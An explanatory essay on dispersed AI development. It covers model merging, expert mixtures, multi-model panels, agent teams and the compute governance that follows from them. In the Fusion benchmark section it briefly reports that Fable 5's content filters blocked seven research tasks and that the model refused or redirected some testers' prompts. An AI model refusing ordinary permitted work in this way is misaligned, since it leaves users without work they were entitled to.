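At 4 bits per weight, a model with 2.8 trillion weights fills 1.4 terabytes. That is about the entire memory of a server with eight B200 chips, leaving no space for the text the model is working on, so running such a model privately takes at least two servers. Covenant-72B's participants would have paid $50 an hour for one server. At that rate, two cost almost $900,000 a year. A medium-sized company or a well-funded criminal group could afford this, but few individuals could.

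Retraining all the weights is more demanding. In a common set-up, the weights, gradients and other records take about 16 bytes per weight, or 45 terabytes in total, enough to fill the memory of about 250 B200 chips. Many users instead train only a small set of additional weights, but they usually do this to adapt a model to a purpose rather than to keep up with the frontier.

Serving the public takes far more chips. If each of Fireworks' 40 trillion daily tokens used 30 billion weights, processing them would take 2 × 30 × 10^9 × 40 × 10^12, or 2.4 × 10^24, operations a day. About 56,000 H100 chips could do this at half their peak speed. Hosts can use fewer chips by reusing earlier calculations, but only large companies can operate on this scale. The chips are also unevenly spread across countries. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 per cent of the world's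 AI computing capacity since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China.

People who need a model only occasionally can rent one cheaply from a host. At the developers' advertised prices, one of UK AISI's simulated attacks cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. Renters depend on their host, though they have many to choose from. People who want to run a model on their own computer have to accept a smaller one that lags further behind the frontier. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises a finding from August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the frontier's performance within a year.

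## Can separately trained parts be joined into one strong model?

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can fine-tune it, but the improvement normally stays in their own copy, even when thousands of people fine-tune the same model. In *Building Machine Learning Models Like Open Source Software* (2023), the computer scientist Colin Raffel proposed that a large community keep improving shared models through many small changes, as programmers do with the Python language. Most developers stop updating a pretrained model once they release it. If Python's developers had done that, it would still lack Unicode support and many other features.

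Contributors would need a way to send small changes instead of a full set of weights. Maintainers would have to merge changes that several people made at the same time, and test whether a change did any harm. Testing is harder than in software, because a model can be acceptable for a purpose but never correct, and measuring it on dozens of tasks is expensive. The duels in Teutonic-I, where a program compared each submission with the current best checkpoint, are a crude version of such a test. Raffel hoped that community development would shift power away from large companies. That depends first on whether separate changes can be merged.

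### Averaging weights

The simplest way to merge two models of the same design is to average each weight in one with its counterpart in the other. This can fail completely, because very different weights can compute the same function. For example, a tiny network might multiply its input x by two weights in turn. It computes 6x whether the weights are 2 and 3 or −2 and −3. Averaging these two versions gives weights of 0 and 0, so the merged network always outputs 0.

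A shared starting point avoids this. If two people start from (2, 3) and train their copies to (2.2, 3) and (2, 3.2), the copies compute 6.6x and 6.4x. Their average, (2.1, 3.1), computes 6.51x, about halfway between the two.

Real language models behave similarly. In *Branch-Train-Merge*, Li, Gururangan and colleagues (2022) averaged models that had started from the same random weights but had each learned from a different kind of text since the beginning of training. The result had a perplexity in the thousands, compared with around 20 for ordinary models of the same sizes. Averaging worked only if the models first went through a period of shared training. Low-communication methods such as DiLoCo also average weights, but they do so every few hundred steps, before the copies drift far apart.

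Even models that start from the same base can drift too far apart to be merged by averaging their weights. In *Train Separately, Merge Together*, Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues (2026) started with a model of 7 billion weights that scored 31.3 on a broad set of tests. They trained separate copies for mathematics, code, tool use and safety. When the copies had only gone through post-training, the averaged model scored 36.9. When some had first been trained on large amounts of specialised text, it scored 6.5. Plain averaging therefore limits how much new material each contributor can add.

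Size does not seem to be an obstacle. The German consultancy TNG merged two models with 671 billion weights each, DeepSeek's V3-0324 and R1, as Klagges, Dahlke and colleagues (2025) describe in *Assembly of Experts*. R1 reasons at length before it answers, while V3-0324 is briefer. DeepSeek had developed both from the same base model, DeepSeek-V3. For each weight that it merged, TNG calculated

merged weight = (1 − λ) × V3-0324 weight + λ × R1 weight

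and tried many values of λ. Every merged model worked, although some traits changed abruptly. When R1's share passed about 0.504, for example, the merged model suddenly began to mark off its reasoning as R1 does.

DeepSeek's models use a mixture-of-experts design, in which most layers contain many sub-networks (experts) and a router picks a few of them for each token. TNG's published merge, Chimera, takes its routed experts from R1 and everything else from V3-0324. Without further training, it scored about as well as R1 while writing 40 per cent fewer tokens. TNG (2025) reports that a successor merged from three DeepSeek models was better than R1 but "not quite" as good as the best of the three. In December 2025 TNG announced that its Chimera models had served over a trillion tokens.

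These merges gave users a better balance of quality and cost, but none was stronger than its best parent. Klagges and colleagues compared Chimera only with its parents, so nobody knows how it would compare with a model trained as a single model for the same purpose. DeepSeek had trained all the parents, and TNG only merged them.

### Adding and subtracting skills

Averaging two fine-tuned models also dilutes what each has learned. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, avoided this by working with the changes instead of the finished weights. They subtracted the base model's weights from those of the fine-tuned model to get a task vector:

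τ = θ(fine-tuned) − θ(base)

Anyone with the same base can then add several task vectors to it, using λ to set the strength of the change:

θ(new) = θ(base) + λ × (τ₁ + τ₂ + …)

For example, a base model might have three weights, (1.0, 2.0, 0.5). Fine-tuning on legal text changes them to (1.4, 2.0, 0.5), and fine-tuning on medical text changes them to (1.0, 2.0, 0.2). The task vectors, which are the differences from the base weights, are (0.4, 0, 0) and (0, 0, −0.3). With λ = 1, adding both to the base weights gives (1.4, 2.0, 0.2), which keeps each change in full, while averaging the two models would halve both changes.

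In tests on image classifiers, Ilharco and colleagues found that a model with two added task vectors kept 98.9 per cent of the specialised models' accuracy on average. The best model with all eight vectors kept 91.2 per cent. Subtracting a task vector can also reduce a behaviour. When the team fine-tuned the language model GPT-2 Large on toxic comments and subtracted the resulting vector from the original model, the share of toxic outputs fell from 4.8 to 0.8 per cent, and perplexity on ordinary text rose only from 16.4 to 16.9.

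Adding the vectors works well if they are nearly orthogonal, meaning they change the model in unrelated directions. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) calls this assumption critical. *When is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?* (2025) proves, for simple yes-or-no classification tasks, that addition succeeds when the tasks are unrelated or aligned. Conflicting tasks interfere with each other. In the example above, a third contributor's vector of (−0.4, 0.1, 0) would cancel the legal training.

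A method called TIES reduces interference by ignoring small changes and then, for each weight, averaging only the changes in the direction with the larger total. If three vectors would change a weight by +0.5, +0.3 and −0.4, their plain average is 0.13. TIES discards the −0.4 and averages the other two, which gives 0.4. The result is close to the changes from the two contributors who agree, but the third contributor's change to that weight is lost.

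In the experiment closest to Raffel's idea, Ilharco and colleagues took 427 compatible models that strangers had published online and added each one's task vector to models they had fine-tuned themselves for four language tasks. This took almost no compute, but even the best vector for each task raised the average score only from 78.1 to 78.6.

### Training experts apart

Branch-Train-Merge avoids interference by keeping the separately trained models whole. Li and colleagues trained one seed model on mixed text, copied it, and trained each copy on a single kind of text, such as court opinions or Reddit posts. To write a new token, the system combines the predictions of these experts, giving more weight to those that have predicted the text so far most accurately:

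P(next token) = Σⱼ P(expert j fits the text) × Pⱼ(next token)

Suppose a legal expert fits the text with probability 0.9 and a medical expert with probability 0.1. If they give the word "court" probabilities of 0.6 and 0.1, the combined probability is 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.55.

Eight experts of 1.3 billion weights each reached an average perplexity (lower is better) of 14.6 on 16 kinds of text, while a single model of that size reached 16.3 after the same number of training updates. The gain depended on specialisation, since experts trained on random samples of the mixed text scored 18.9, worse than the single model. In a larger test, 64 experts with 22.4 billion weights in total performed about as well as a single 1.3-billion-weight model trained with 2.5 times as much computing.

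The drawback is that the experts never become one model, which makes it hard to post-train them together. Sukhbaatar, Golovneva and colleagues (2024), in *Branch-Train-MiX*, therefore joined them into a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of a language model has an attention part, which relates tokens to one another, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. Branch-Train-MiX averages the experts' attention weights but keeps their feed-forward parts side by side. For each token x, a router chooses two of these parts, F₁ and F₂, and decides how much each counts:

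output = g₁ × F₁(x) + g₂ × F₂(x)

Researchers at Meta made three copies of Llama 2 7B and trained them separately on mathematics, code and Wikipedia. Specialising made the copies forget other things. The score of the copy trained on code, for example, fell from 58.5 to 29.9 on a trivia test. The team therefore included the original model as a fourth expert when it joined the copies. It then trained the joined model on all the data, which took 23 per cent of the compute. Contributors who cannot share their data, or who lack the chips to train the whole joined model, could not complete this last step.

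### Experts from private data

Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025), in *FlexOlmo*, removed the joint training so that organisations such as hospitals could contribute without handing over their records:

1. All data owners receive the same public model, which has 7 billion weights.
2. Each owner adds a second feed-forward part to every layer and trains it on private data. The public model's own weights stay frozen.
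3. The owner also trains an entry for the router, a list of numbers that indicates which text the new part suits.
4. Someone places all the new parts and router entries next to the public model's. The joined model then works without further training, though adjusting the router on public text improves it.

The owners never communicate, but their parts fit together because each was trained alongside the same frozen model. In a test with three added parts, the joined model averaged 46.7 before any router adjustment. A version without this coordinated training scored 38.8, barely better than the public model's 36.9.

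The full version, with seven added parts and 37 billion weights, averaged 52.4 on a wider set of tests, compared with 42.4 for the public model. That is a gain of 24 per cent, although the paper's headline figure is 41 per cent. An owner can later withdraw by having its part removed. When Shi and colleagues removed the news expert, the model got worse at writing news but hardly changed on unrelated tasks.

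Some private data can be extracted from the joined model. In a simulated attack, the researchers recovered 0.7 per cent of the sampled mathematics documents from it, compared with 0.1 per cent from a model not trained on them. They recommend stronger protection for sensitive data. They also acted as all the data owners, using datasets they had prepared, so the experiment shows little about how real institutions would cooperate.

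Many institutions could afford this training. Each owner trained on 50 billion tokens, which takes at least 2 × 10^21 FLOP for a model of this size. Eight H100 chips running at half their peak speed could do that in about a week.

Morrison and colleagues extended the method to post-training. Freezing all the shared weights no longer worked well, probably because post-training changes a model's general behaviour as well as its knowledge. So they let each expert change more of the shared weights in the later stages, and averaged those weights when they joined the experts. They also trained the router on a sample of everyone's fine-tuning data, so contributors would have to share a little of it.

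The table compares joined models with models trained whole. Each study used its own tests, so scores are comparable only within a row.

| Study | Base model alone | Joined model | Trained whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sukhbaatar and colleagues | 40.7 | 47.9 | 47.3 |
| Shi and colleagues (three added parts) | 36.9 | 47.8 | 46.3, or 51.5 with twice the compute |
| Morrison and colleagues | 31.3 | 49.1 | 50.5 |

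At this scale, joined models score close to models trained whole on average, but lower on some tasks. In the 2026 study by Morrison and colleagues, the joined model scored 49.9 on code, while the retrained model scored 59.6. On general chat, the joined model scored 38.7, ten points below the model it started from, and the retrained model scored 43.2.

Separate training has a clear advantage when a model needs frequent updates. Suppose maintainers add ten skills one at a time, each with a dataset of the same size. If they retrain on everything after each addition, they process 1 + 2 + … + 10 = 55 datasets, compared with ten, plus a little data for the router, if they train each skill separately. Maintainers can also replace one expert without changing the others, which brings this approach very close to what Raffel wanted.

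### Blocks with their own goals

BlockTrain, from the company Spheroid Labs, trains a model from random weights instead of starting with a base model (Toth and Oprisa, 2026, *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain*). Each worker trains one block of consecutive layers. Every block is trained on the same objective, predicting the correct next character, whereas in ordinary training a layer in the middle of a model has no objective of its own and relies on the error signal from later layers.

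During training, a block receives the preceding text and a noisy version of the answer:

z = e + σ × ε

Here e is a list of numbers that represents the correct character, ε is random noise, and σ sets the amount of noise. One block is trained with a lot of noise, the next with less, and so on. The finished model starts from pure noise, and each block in turn refines the previous block's prediction. If there is too little noise in training, a block can recover the answer from its input without learning anything from the text, so it does very well in training but fails when the model generates text.

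In the main experiment, three blocks of four layers each reached a loss of 1.359 on Wikipedia text (lower is better), close to the roughly 1.32 of a similar model trained in the usual way. Random guessing would give about 5.5. A shorter run on three machines connected over the public internet reached 1.811. Smaller blocks did worse in short runs with twelve layers, where three blocks reached 2.196 and twelve single-layer blocks reached 2.728, so workers cannot make their share of the model as small as they like.

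The model had only about 40 million weights. Toth and Oprisa report that a worker needs roughly 500 times less memory than training the full model would take, but a worker who trains one of three equal blocks should save only about two thirds. They also ran a network of 75.8 billion weights across several machines, but its weights were random, so the run tested speed and not ability.

BlockTrain's workers must still agree on the model's design, the noise levels and the numbers that represent each character. A coordinator averages their updates. BlockTrain is therefore more a form of decentralised training than a way to join parts that different makers built independently.

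### Who supplies the base model

Task vectors, Branch-Train-MiX and FlexOlmo all start from a base model whose weights every contributor can use. They let many contributors share the work of adaptation but leave the largest part of the work to whoever trained the base. In FlexOlmo, the public model accounted for 1 trillion of the 1.4 trillion training tokens. Contributors also depend on the publisher's timetable, because task vectors and experts made for one base generally will not work with a newly trained one. A community that wanted to keep up would have to repeat much of its work with each new base.

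Contributors might be able to train a modest base model together and do most of the training separately. Li and colleagues found that Branch-Train-Merge gave strong results even when shared training took only 10 per cent of the compute. With a base model trained only on JavaScript code, the experts still did slightly better than a single model trained on all the text. However, the experts tested had at most 1.3 billion weights.

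Branch-Train-Merge can even work without a base model, because it combines the experts' predictions rather than their weights. With no shared training, eight experts of 1.3 billion weights reached a perplexity of 15.6, still better than the single model's 16.3. The advantage almost disappeared at two of the three smaller sizes that Li and colleagues tested. The experts also lost much of their advantage on kinds of text that none of them had trained on, which a general model needs to handle well.

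Of these methods, only Branch-Train-Merge without a seed and BlockTrain avoid relying on someone else's base model, and neither has come near the frontier. Kimi K3 has about 70,000 times as many weights as the model trained with BlockTrain. Li's 64 experts had 17 times as many weights as the single model they matched, which gives little reason to think that many small experts would add up to a frontier model. A group that wanted a strong joined model today would do better to start from an open-weight model such as Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot's further-trained version of Kimi K3, but it would then depend on Moonshot for the next base model.

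## Can a group of models outdo the best single model?

Merging weights requires models that anyone can download, and usually ones with the same base. A user can combine finished answers without meeting either condition, by sending one question to several companies' hosted models and asking another model to turn the replies into a single answer. This requires no training. In 2026 companies began to sell panels of models like this as ready-made products, and some advertised better results than any single model available.

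### Why combining answers can help

Suppose that three models each answer 70 per cent of yes-or-no questions correctly, and that a panel goes with the majority. If the models' errors are independent, the panel is right whenever all three or exactly two of them are right:

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784

The panel therefore scores 78.4 per cent, and five such models would score 83.7. If the three models always make the same mistakes, the panel scores 70 per cent, the same as one model. If they behave like one model on half of the questions and independently on the rest, the panel scores 74.2.

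Voting can also be less accurate than using the best model alone. If one model is right 90 per cent of the time and two others 70 per cent, with independent errors, the majority is right only 86.8 per cent of the time, because the weaker models sometimes outvote the strong one. Voting works best among models of similar quality that fail on different questions.

### How often models make the same mistakes

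Language models share many of their errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on exam questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with the 33 per cent expected by chance. The more accurate two models were, the more often their errors matched, even if they came from different companies. A Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two.

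Forecasts show a similar pattern. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the errors of GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77. Among human forecasters, the figure is typically 0.1 to 0.3. If n forecasters have errors of equal size that average zero, and every pair has correlation ρ, averaging their forecasts shrinks the mean squared error to this fraction of one forecaster's:

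ρ + (1 − ρ) / n

For three people with a correlation of 0.2, averaging removes 53 per cent of the error. For the three models it removes 15 per cent, and even an unlimited number of similar models could remove only 23 per cent. GPT-4o is now an old model, and the correlation depends on the task. On 500 calculation problems, *The ORCA Benchmark* (2025) found correlations of roughly 0.38 to 0.65 between newer models, although it compared all their answers, not only the wrong ones.

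*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that the majority answer of 15 models was right 84.3 per cent of the time, while the best model alone was right 90.5 per cent of the time. Models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions. If the questions had four options, that figure is weak evidence that a better way of choosing among the answers could gain a lot, because 15 people guessing at random would include at least one correct answer 98.7 per cent of the time.

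One remedy is to choose panel members that work differently. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, measured this with a file compressor. They collected responses from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and compressed them separately and in pairs. Two texts with common patterns compress better together than apart. With C for the compressed size, the distance between responses x and y is

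(C(xy) − the smaller of C(x) and C(y)) / the larger of C(x) and C(y)

If two responses compress to 1,000 and 1,200 bytes separately and to 2,000 bytes together, the distance between them is (2,000 − 1,000) / 1,200, or 0.83. Tieman and Markou then removed the part of this distance that text length and character frequencies would explain. Pairs of models with a larger remaining distance shared fewer wrong answers on ten unrelated sets of questions. Differences in the responses' meaning did not predict fewer shared wrong answers once the remaining distance was held fixed.

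Panels of five models chosen in this way gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers than other equally capable panels. The number of correct answers rose only slightly, because a panel gave no answer unless at least three members agreed.

### OpenRouter's Fusion test

A panel does not have to vote. OpenRouter, a company that sells access to many developers' models through one API, also sells a product called Fusion, which Thomas describes in *Surpassing Frontier Performance with Fusion*:

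1. Several models research the same question in parallel, each with its own web searches.
2. A judge model compares their reports and lists agreements, contradictions, gaps and points that only one of them found.
3. A final model, the synthesiser, uses this analysis to write one answer.

Unlike a vote, this procedure can keep a correct finding that only one member made. In June 2026 OpenRouter tested it on DRACO, a set of 100 research tasks from Perplexity AI. Each task has about 39 grading criteria, and answers lose points for factual errors. Gemini 3.1 Pro graded every answer three times, and Claude Opus 4.8 was the synthesiser for all the panels.

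| System | Score (%) |
|---|---|
| Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 | 69.0 |
| Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68.3 |
| Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 | 67.6 |
| Opus 4.8 and a second run of Opus 4.8 | 65.5 |
| Fable 5 alone | 65.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 64.7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro alone | 60.3 |
| GPT-5.5 alone | 60.0 |
| Opus 4.8 alone | 58.8 |

The panel of three cheap models came close to Anthropic's Fable 5 at half the cost, but it relied on Opus 4.8, an expensive closed model, to write its answers.

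The comparison with Fable 5 is also uncertain. Fable 5's content filters blocked seven of the tasks, so its scores cover only the other 93. Its score for the full set could be from 60.7 to 67.7, depending on how it would have done on those seven, and the cheap panel's score lies within that range. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 also refused some of other testers' prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8.

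Scores depend heavily on the test's set-up. Thomas (2026) published a first version in May as *Surpassing Frontier Performance with Model Fusion*. Between that version and June's, DeepSeek V4 Pro's solo score rose almost 20 points from 40.6, and Kimi K2.6's rose from 27.3 to 53.7. Both gains are larger than any panel's lead over its best member in the June table. Thomas also suspects that a fixed limit on tool use lowered Opus 4.8's score. If each panel member had its own tool allowance, part of a panel's advantage may come from doing more research.

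Adding more models did not always help. In the May test, a panel of Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 scored 66.0, and adding Gemini 3.1 Pro left it almost unchanged at 65.9. The addition raised the score on academic questions by 2.4 points and lowered it on general knowledge by 2.7.

TrustedRouter, which sells a rival product, repeated the June test and published its code and results. Its *New SOTA* (2026) reports a score of 70.6 for a panel of five models with Opus 4.8 as synthesiser, compared with 63.0 for the best single model, GPT-5.5. That supports OpenRouter's main finding. But when GPT-5.5 wrote the final answers from the same five reports, the score fell to 62.2, slightly below GPT-5.5 alone. The panel of three cheap models scored 62.6 with Opus 4.8 as synthesiser, so it did not beat the best single model in this test. TrustedRouter had each answer graded only once, so small differences are unreliable.

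Both tests come from companies that sell panels. The team behind vLLM, a widely used program for running models, has also built the method into its routing software, so anyone can now set up a panel. The team's *Beyond One Model* cites OpenRouter's numbers as a reason to take panels seriously, but notes that the quality of panels still needs a larger public evaluation.

### One model as its own panel

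One result in OpenRouter's table weakens the case for mixing different companies' models. Two runs of Opus 4.8, merged by Opus 4.8, scored 6.7 points more than one run. Replacing the second run with GPT-5.5 added only another 2.1 points, so about three quarters of the improvement required no second developer. A model picks each word partly at random, so two runs of the same model make different searches and find different sources.

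*Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents* (2025) tested this more systematically. It compared mixture-of-agents, an earlier name for panels whose answers a further model merges, with Self-MoA, which merges several answers from the single best model. Self-MoA scored 6.6 points higher on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of how often a judge prefers a system's answers, and 3.8 per cent higher on average across tests of knowledge, code and mathematics. Weaker members made the panel's answers more varied, but the loss of average quality outweighed the benefit, much as it did with the two weaker voters in the example with 90 and 70 per cent. Mixing could still help when the members were about equally strong but good at different things, and the extra 2.1 points from GPT-5.5 may be a case of this.

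### Sakana's Fugu

The Tokyo company Sakana AI trains a language model to decide which other models to use. Its *Sakana Fugu Technical Report* (2026) describes two versions, each of which looks like a single model to the customer.

The faster one, Fugu, picks one model for each request. To train it, Sakana AI ran every model in its pool several times on a large set of questions with known answers. It turned each model's average score, r, into a target probability of being chosen:

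pⱼ = e^(rⱼ/τ) / Σₖ e^(rₖ/τ)

The setting τ controls how strongly the target favours the best model. With τ = 0.1, a model that scores 0.8 on a question gets a probability of 88 per cent and one that scores 0.6 gets 12 per cent. Fugu learned to predict these probabilities from the question alone. Sakana AI then adjusted Fugu on longer programming jobs by trying many small variations and keeping those that completed the most jobs.

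The stronger version, Fugu-Ultra, writes a plan of up to five steps. Each step names a subtask, the model that should do it, and the earlier results that model may see. In training, a plan scored 0 if the software could not read it, 0.5 if it led to a wrong answer and 1 if it led to the right one. Restricting what each model sees was important because, when all the models could see everything, later ones tended to continue with the first model's approach and contributed little of their own.

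The pool included Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The table compares both versions with the best of these three on six of the eleven tests.

| Test | Fugu-Ultra | Fugu | Best of the three alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro (repairing software) | 73.7 | 59.0 | 69.2 (Opus 4.8) |
| Terminal Bench 2.1 (command-line work) | 82.1 | 80.2 | 78.2 (GPT-5.5) |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 95.5 | 95.5 | 94.3 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
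| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 50.0 | 47.2 | 49.8 (Opus 4.8) |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 58.7 | 60.1 | 58.9 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| MRCRv2 (finding details in long texts) | 93.6 | 86.6 | 94.8 (GPT-5.5) |

Fugu-Ultra beat the best single model on seven of the eleven tests, tied on one and lost on three. Some of the gains seem to come from real differences between the models. On Terminal Bench, for instance, Fugu switched between GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 within a task, using Opus 4.8 at critical points in the debugging. On SWE-Bench Pro, however, Fugu scored ten points less than Opus 4.8, even though it could have used Opus 4.8 every time.

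Sakana AI mostly used the other developers' published scores, so some differences may come from how the tests were set up. It also ran several experiments with identical settings for every system. In one, each system made 123 attempts to improve the training of a small language model. Fugu-Ultra reached an average error of 0.9774 and the best single model 0.9781. Each system had three runs, and the gap is smaller than the standard deviation of 0.0019 between Fugu-Ultra's runs, so there is no clear difference.

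Fable 5, which was not in the pool, scored 80.0 on SWE-Bench Pro by itself. *Fable平替登顶真相* (新智元, 2026), a Chinese news report, pointed this out and noted in its headline that Fugu had used Opus rather than beaten it.

### Will networks of models always lead?

Andrew Trask, who leads the non-profit OpenMined, draws a sweeping conclusion from the Fusion test in *Today's Frontier AI companies will never exceed the AI capability frontier again*. He argues that different models make different mistakes, which largely cancel out in a well-weighted combination, and that if a company releases a stronger model, a network of models can add it and become stronger too. Trask calls this the Hydra effect and compares it to the early internet, which absorbed each new mainframe and was always more powerful than any one of them.

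The essay similarly argues that a router could keep costs down by sending each question only to the few models that are good at it, just as a librarian asked for the rules of chess goes to the right shelf instead of reading the whole library. Trask also reports a private experiment in which a combination of frontier models scored in the low 50s on the multiple-choice part of Humanity's Last Exam.

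Trask's argument is partly right. A system that could always identify which of its models to trust would never do worse than the best of them, because it could pass on that model's answer. Real systems can't always do this, as TrustedRouter's result with GPT-5.5 and Fugu's result on SWE-Bench Pro show. Mistakes also cancel out less than Trask assumes, because the most accurate models share the most errors.

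Even if outsiders could combine models perfectly, the leading companies would keep an advantage. All the panels that beat Fable 5 in OpenRouter's test used Opus 4.8, and most also used GPT-5.5. A network that needs these models depends on the companies that make them. Those companies can run panels too. In 2025 Anthropic reported that a team in which Claude Opus 4 directed several copies of the smaller Sonnet 4 beat Opus 4 alone by 90 per cent on an internal research test. A developer can also include models it has not released. If it can rent the same public models as outsiders and combines models as skilfully as they do, its panel should be at least as good as theirs.

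Developers could also forbid customers to blend their models with others, a reader of Trask's essay objected. Such a ban would be hard to enforce against a single customer, whose requests look like anyone else's, but a large reseller is easy to identify and needs the developers' cooperation. The ban would not affect open-weight models. Governments can also interrupt access, as the United States did in June 2026 when export controls took Fable 5 off the market. In its launch announcement, *Sakana Fugu*, Sakana AI presented its pool of interchangeable models as protection against such interruptions. Swapping models keeps a service running, but its quality may fall if the missing model was the best one.

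Later results give Trask some support. Sakana AI's *Introducing Fugu Max and Fugu Ultra v2* (2026) reports that the September version of Fugu-Ultra had the best or joint-best score on five of eight tests, one of which Sakana AI designed. On Chartography, a test of reading charts, it scored 48.3, compared with 29.5 for Fable 5. Its pool did not include Fable 5, Fable 5.1 or GPT-6 Astra. A group can therefore beat models stronger than any of its members, at least on some tasks.

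But single models still came first on the other three tests, and there seems to be no published test of a panel against Fable 5.2, the best closed model in early December. Trask could reply that a panel that included the newest models would do better still. That is plausible, but the network would then lead only as long as the companies let it use their best models.

The evidence fits a weaker claim, that panels give users some of the next generation's capability early. Sakana AI compares its gains in programming to those from one model generation to the next. For people who rely on older or cheaper models, this could shorten the lag behind the frontier by some months. However, speed and cost limit the benefit. Thomas notes that a Fusion answer often takes two to three times as long as an ordinary one. Thomas also notes that DRACO contains no long-running tasks, which are Fable 5's particular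 strength.

### General ability from many specialists

The patchwork hypothesis of Tomašev and colleagues is that general ability may first appear in a network of agents. This goes further than a panel such as Fusion, whose members all do the same task, because the agents in a patchwork do different tasks, as in the financial report example.

The case for a group of models is mainly economic. A frontier model costs too much for most tasks, so businesses choose cheaper models that are good enough. This creates demand for many specialised agents and for routers that find the right one. Agents also diverge because developers give them different tools and fixed procedures, which make them better in one area but worse in others. Common communication standards, such as Anthropic's Model Context Protocol, let agents find and use one another's skills.

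Tomašev and colleagues expect the network of agents to stay sparse and progress slowly if the cost of connecting them stays high, and to grow more complex very rapidly if that cost falls to almost nothing. General ability could build up gradually or appear suddenly when somebody introduces a better way of assigning tasks. The agents might also hire people for narrow jobs, such as physical work.

This argument explains well why there will be many agents, but less well why the network would reach general ability before a single model does. Companies may use cheap specialist models for routine work even if one expensive model can do all of it. The hypothesis also relied on weaknesses in the models of its time. Tomašev and colleagues cited the finding that most could not complete software tasks that take a person more than three hours. By November 2026, METR put the figure for public models at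 up to 27 hours.

A patchwork would be hard to recognise, because there would be no single system to test for general ability. Tomašev and colleagues suggest tracking the hardest tasks that groups of agents routinely solve but none of their members can solve alone. They also suggest looking for small groups that keep working together and exchange a lot of information.

*Role Differentiation as Ignition of a Collective Information Engine* (Puelma Touzel, 2026) models mathematically how a division of labour might start. Pairs of agents play a game in which each can go ahead or defer. If both go ahead, each loses 1, and if both defer, each gains 3. If only one goes ahead, it gains 6 and the other gains 2. Without a signal to coordinate them, the agents choose at random and average 2.5 each. If they take complementary roles, they average 4 each.

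In this model, stable roles form once the product of four quantities exceeds one: how long an agent's record lasts, how well agents can interpret the records, how clearly the platform transmits them, and how strong the conventions about roles are. A small improvement in any of the four can therefore tip the whole population into stable roles, which may appear one after another or nearly all at once. The company running the platform could predict this change from how the agents' records vary together. This is a theory with simulated agents, and nobody has tested it on agents in commercial use.

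### When teams of agents beat one agent

Whether a team helps depends largely on whether the work can be split. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), by researchers at Google and MIT, compared single agents with several kinds of team. On financial analysis, where agents can work on different parts at the same time, a team with a coordinator did about 80 per cent better than one agent. On a planning task where each step depended on the one before, every kind of team did 39 to 70 per cent worse than a single agent. Agents that worked without a coordinator also passed on far more errors.

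The benefit shrank as the single agent got better, and largely disappeared once that agent could solve about 45 per cent of the tasks alone. That threshold probably does not hold in general. On LiveCodeBench, a test of competitive programming, the best model in Sakana AI's pool scored 88.5 alone, and Fugu-Ultra scored 93.2. But Fugu-Ultra had learned from many examples how to divide the work, while the teams in the earlier study followed fixed patterns.

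Teams of agents also use more computing, which makes them hard to compare with a single agent. Anthropic found that its teams used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat. On a test of finding obscure facts online, the number of tokens an agent used explained 80 per cent of the differences in performance. A single agent with the same budget might therefore achieve some of the same gains. Anthropic built its team entirely from its own models, so a successful team need not involve more than one developer.

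## What would dispersed development do to compute governance?

A company that builds a team of agents from existing models does not have to train anything, so a regulator who watches only training runs would miss the gain in ability. Most proposals for regulating frontier AI still start with training runs. They are a form of compute governance, the use of control or knowledge of AI chips and data centres to regulate AI development. This approach suits a field in which every strong model comes from one very large run by a company that regulators can identify. All four routes away from centralisation weaken that assumption, some far more than others.

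### Why chips are easier to govern than code

The usual case for compute governance, from Sastry and colleagues (2024) in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, rests on four properties of compute. It is detectable, because large-scale training takes thousands of specialised chips and a lot of electricity. It is excludable, because a seller can withhold a chip, whereas data, algorithms and finished models are easy to copy. It is quantifiable, because people can count chips and operations and check the count. Finally, a few companies dominate its supply chain. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) notes that as of 2023 fewer than two dozen factories made advanced chips, most of them run by TSMC, Samsung and Intel. The Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits.

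These properties let a government see who is developing advanced AI and influence who gets to build it. Gretzinger's *The Chip, Not the Code* contrasts AI with encryption, which governments failed to contain because it is mathematics that anyone can reproduce for free. The main methods for training AI are also public, but a developer still needs the chips.

How easily anyone could detect a training run depends on its size. On the European Commission's assumptions about chip speed, one H100 performs about 4.3 × 10^21 operations in 100 days. Dividing a run's training compute by this figure gives the number of chips needed to finish it in 100 days. The last column is based on about 1.1 kilowatts per chip, the average for OpenAI's data centres at the end of 2025.

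| Training compute (FLOP) | H100 chips for 100 days | Electricity |
|---|---|---|
| 10^27 | 234,000 | 255 megawatts |
| 10^26 | 23,400 | 26 megawatts |
| 10^25 | 2,340 | 2.6 megawatts |
| 10^23 | 23 | 26 kilowatts |

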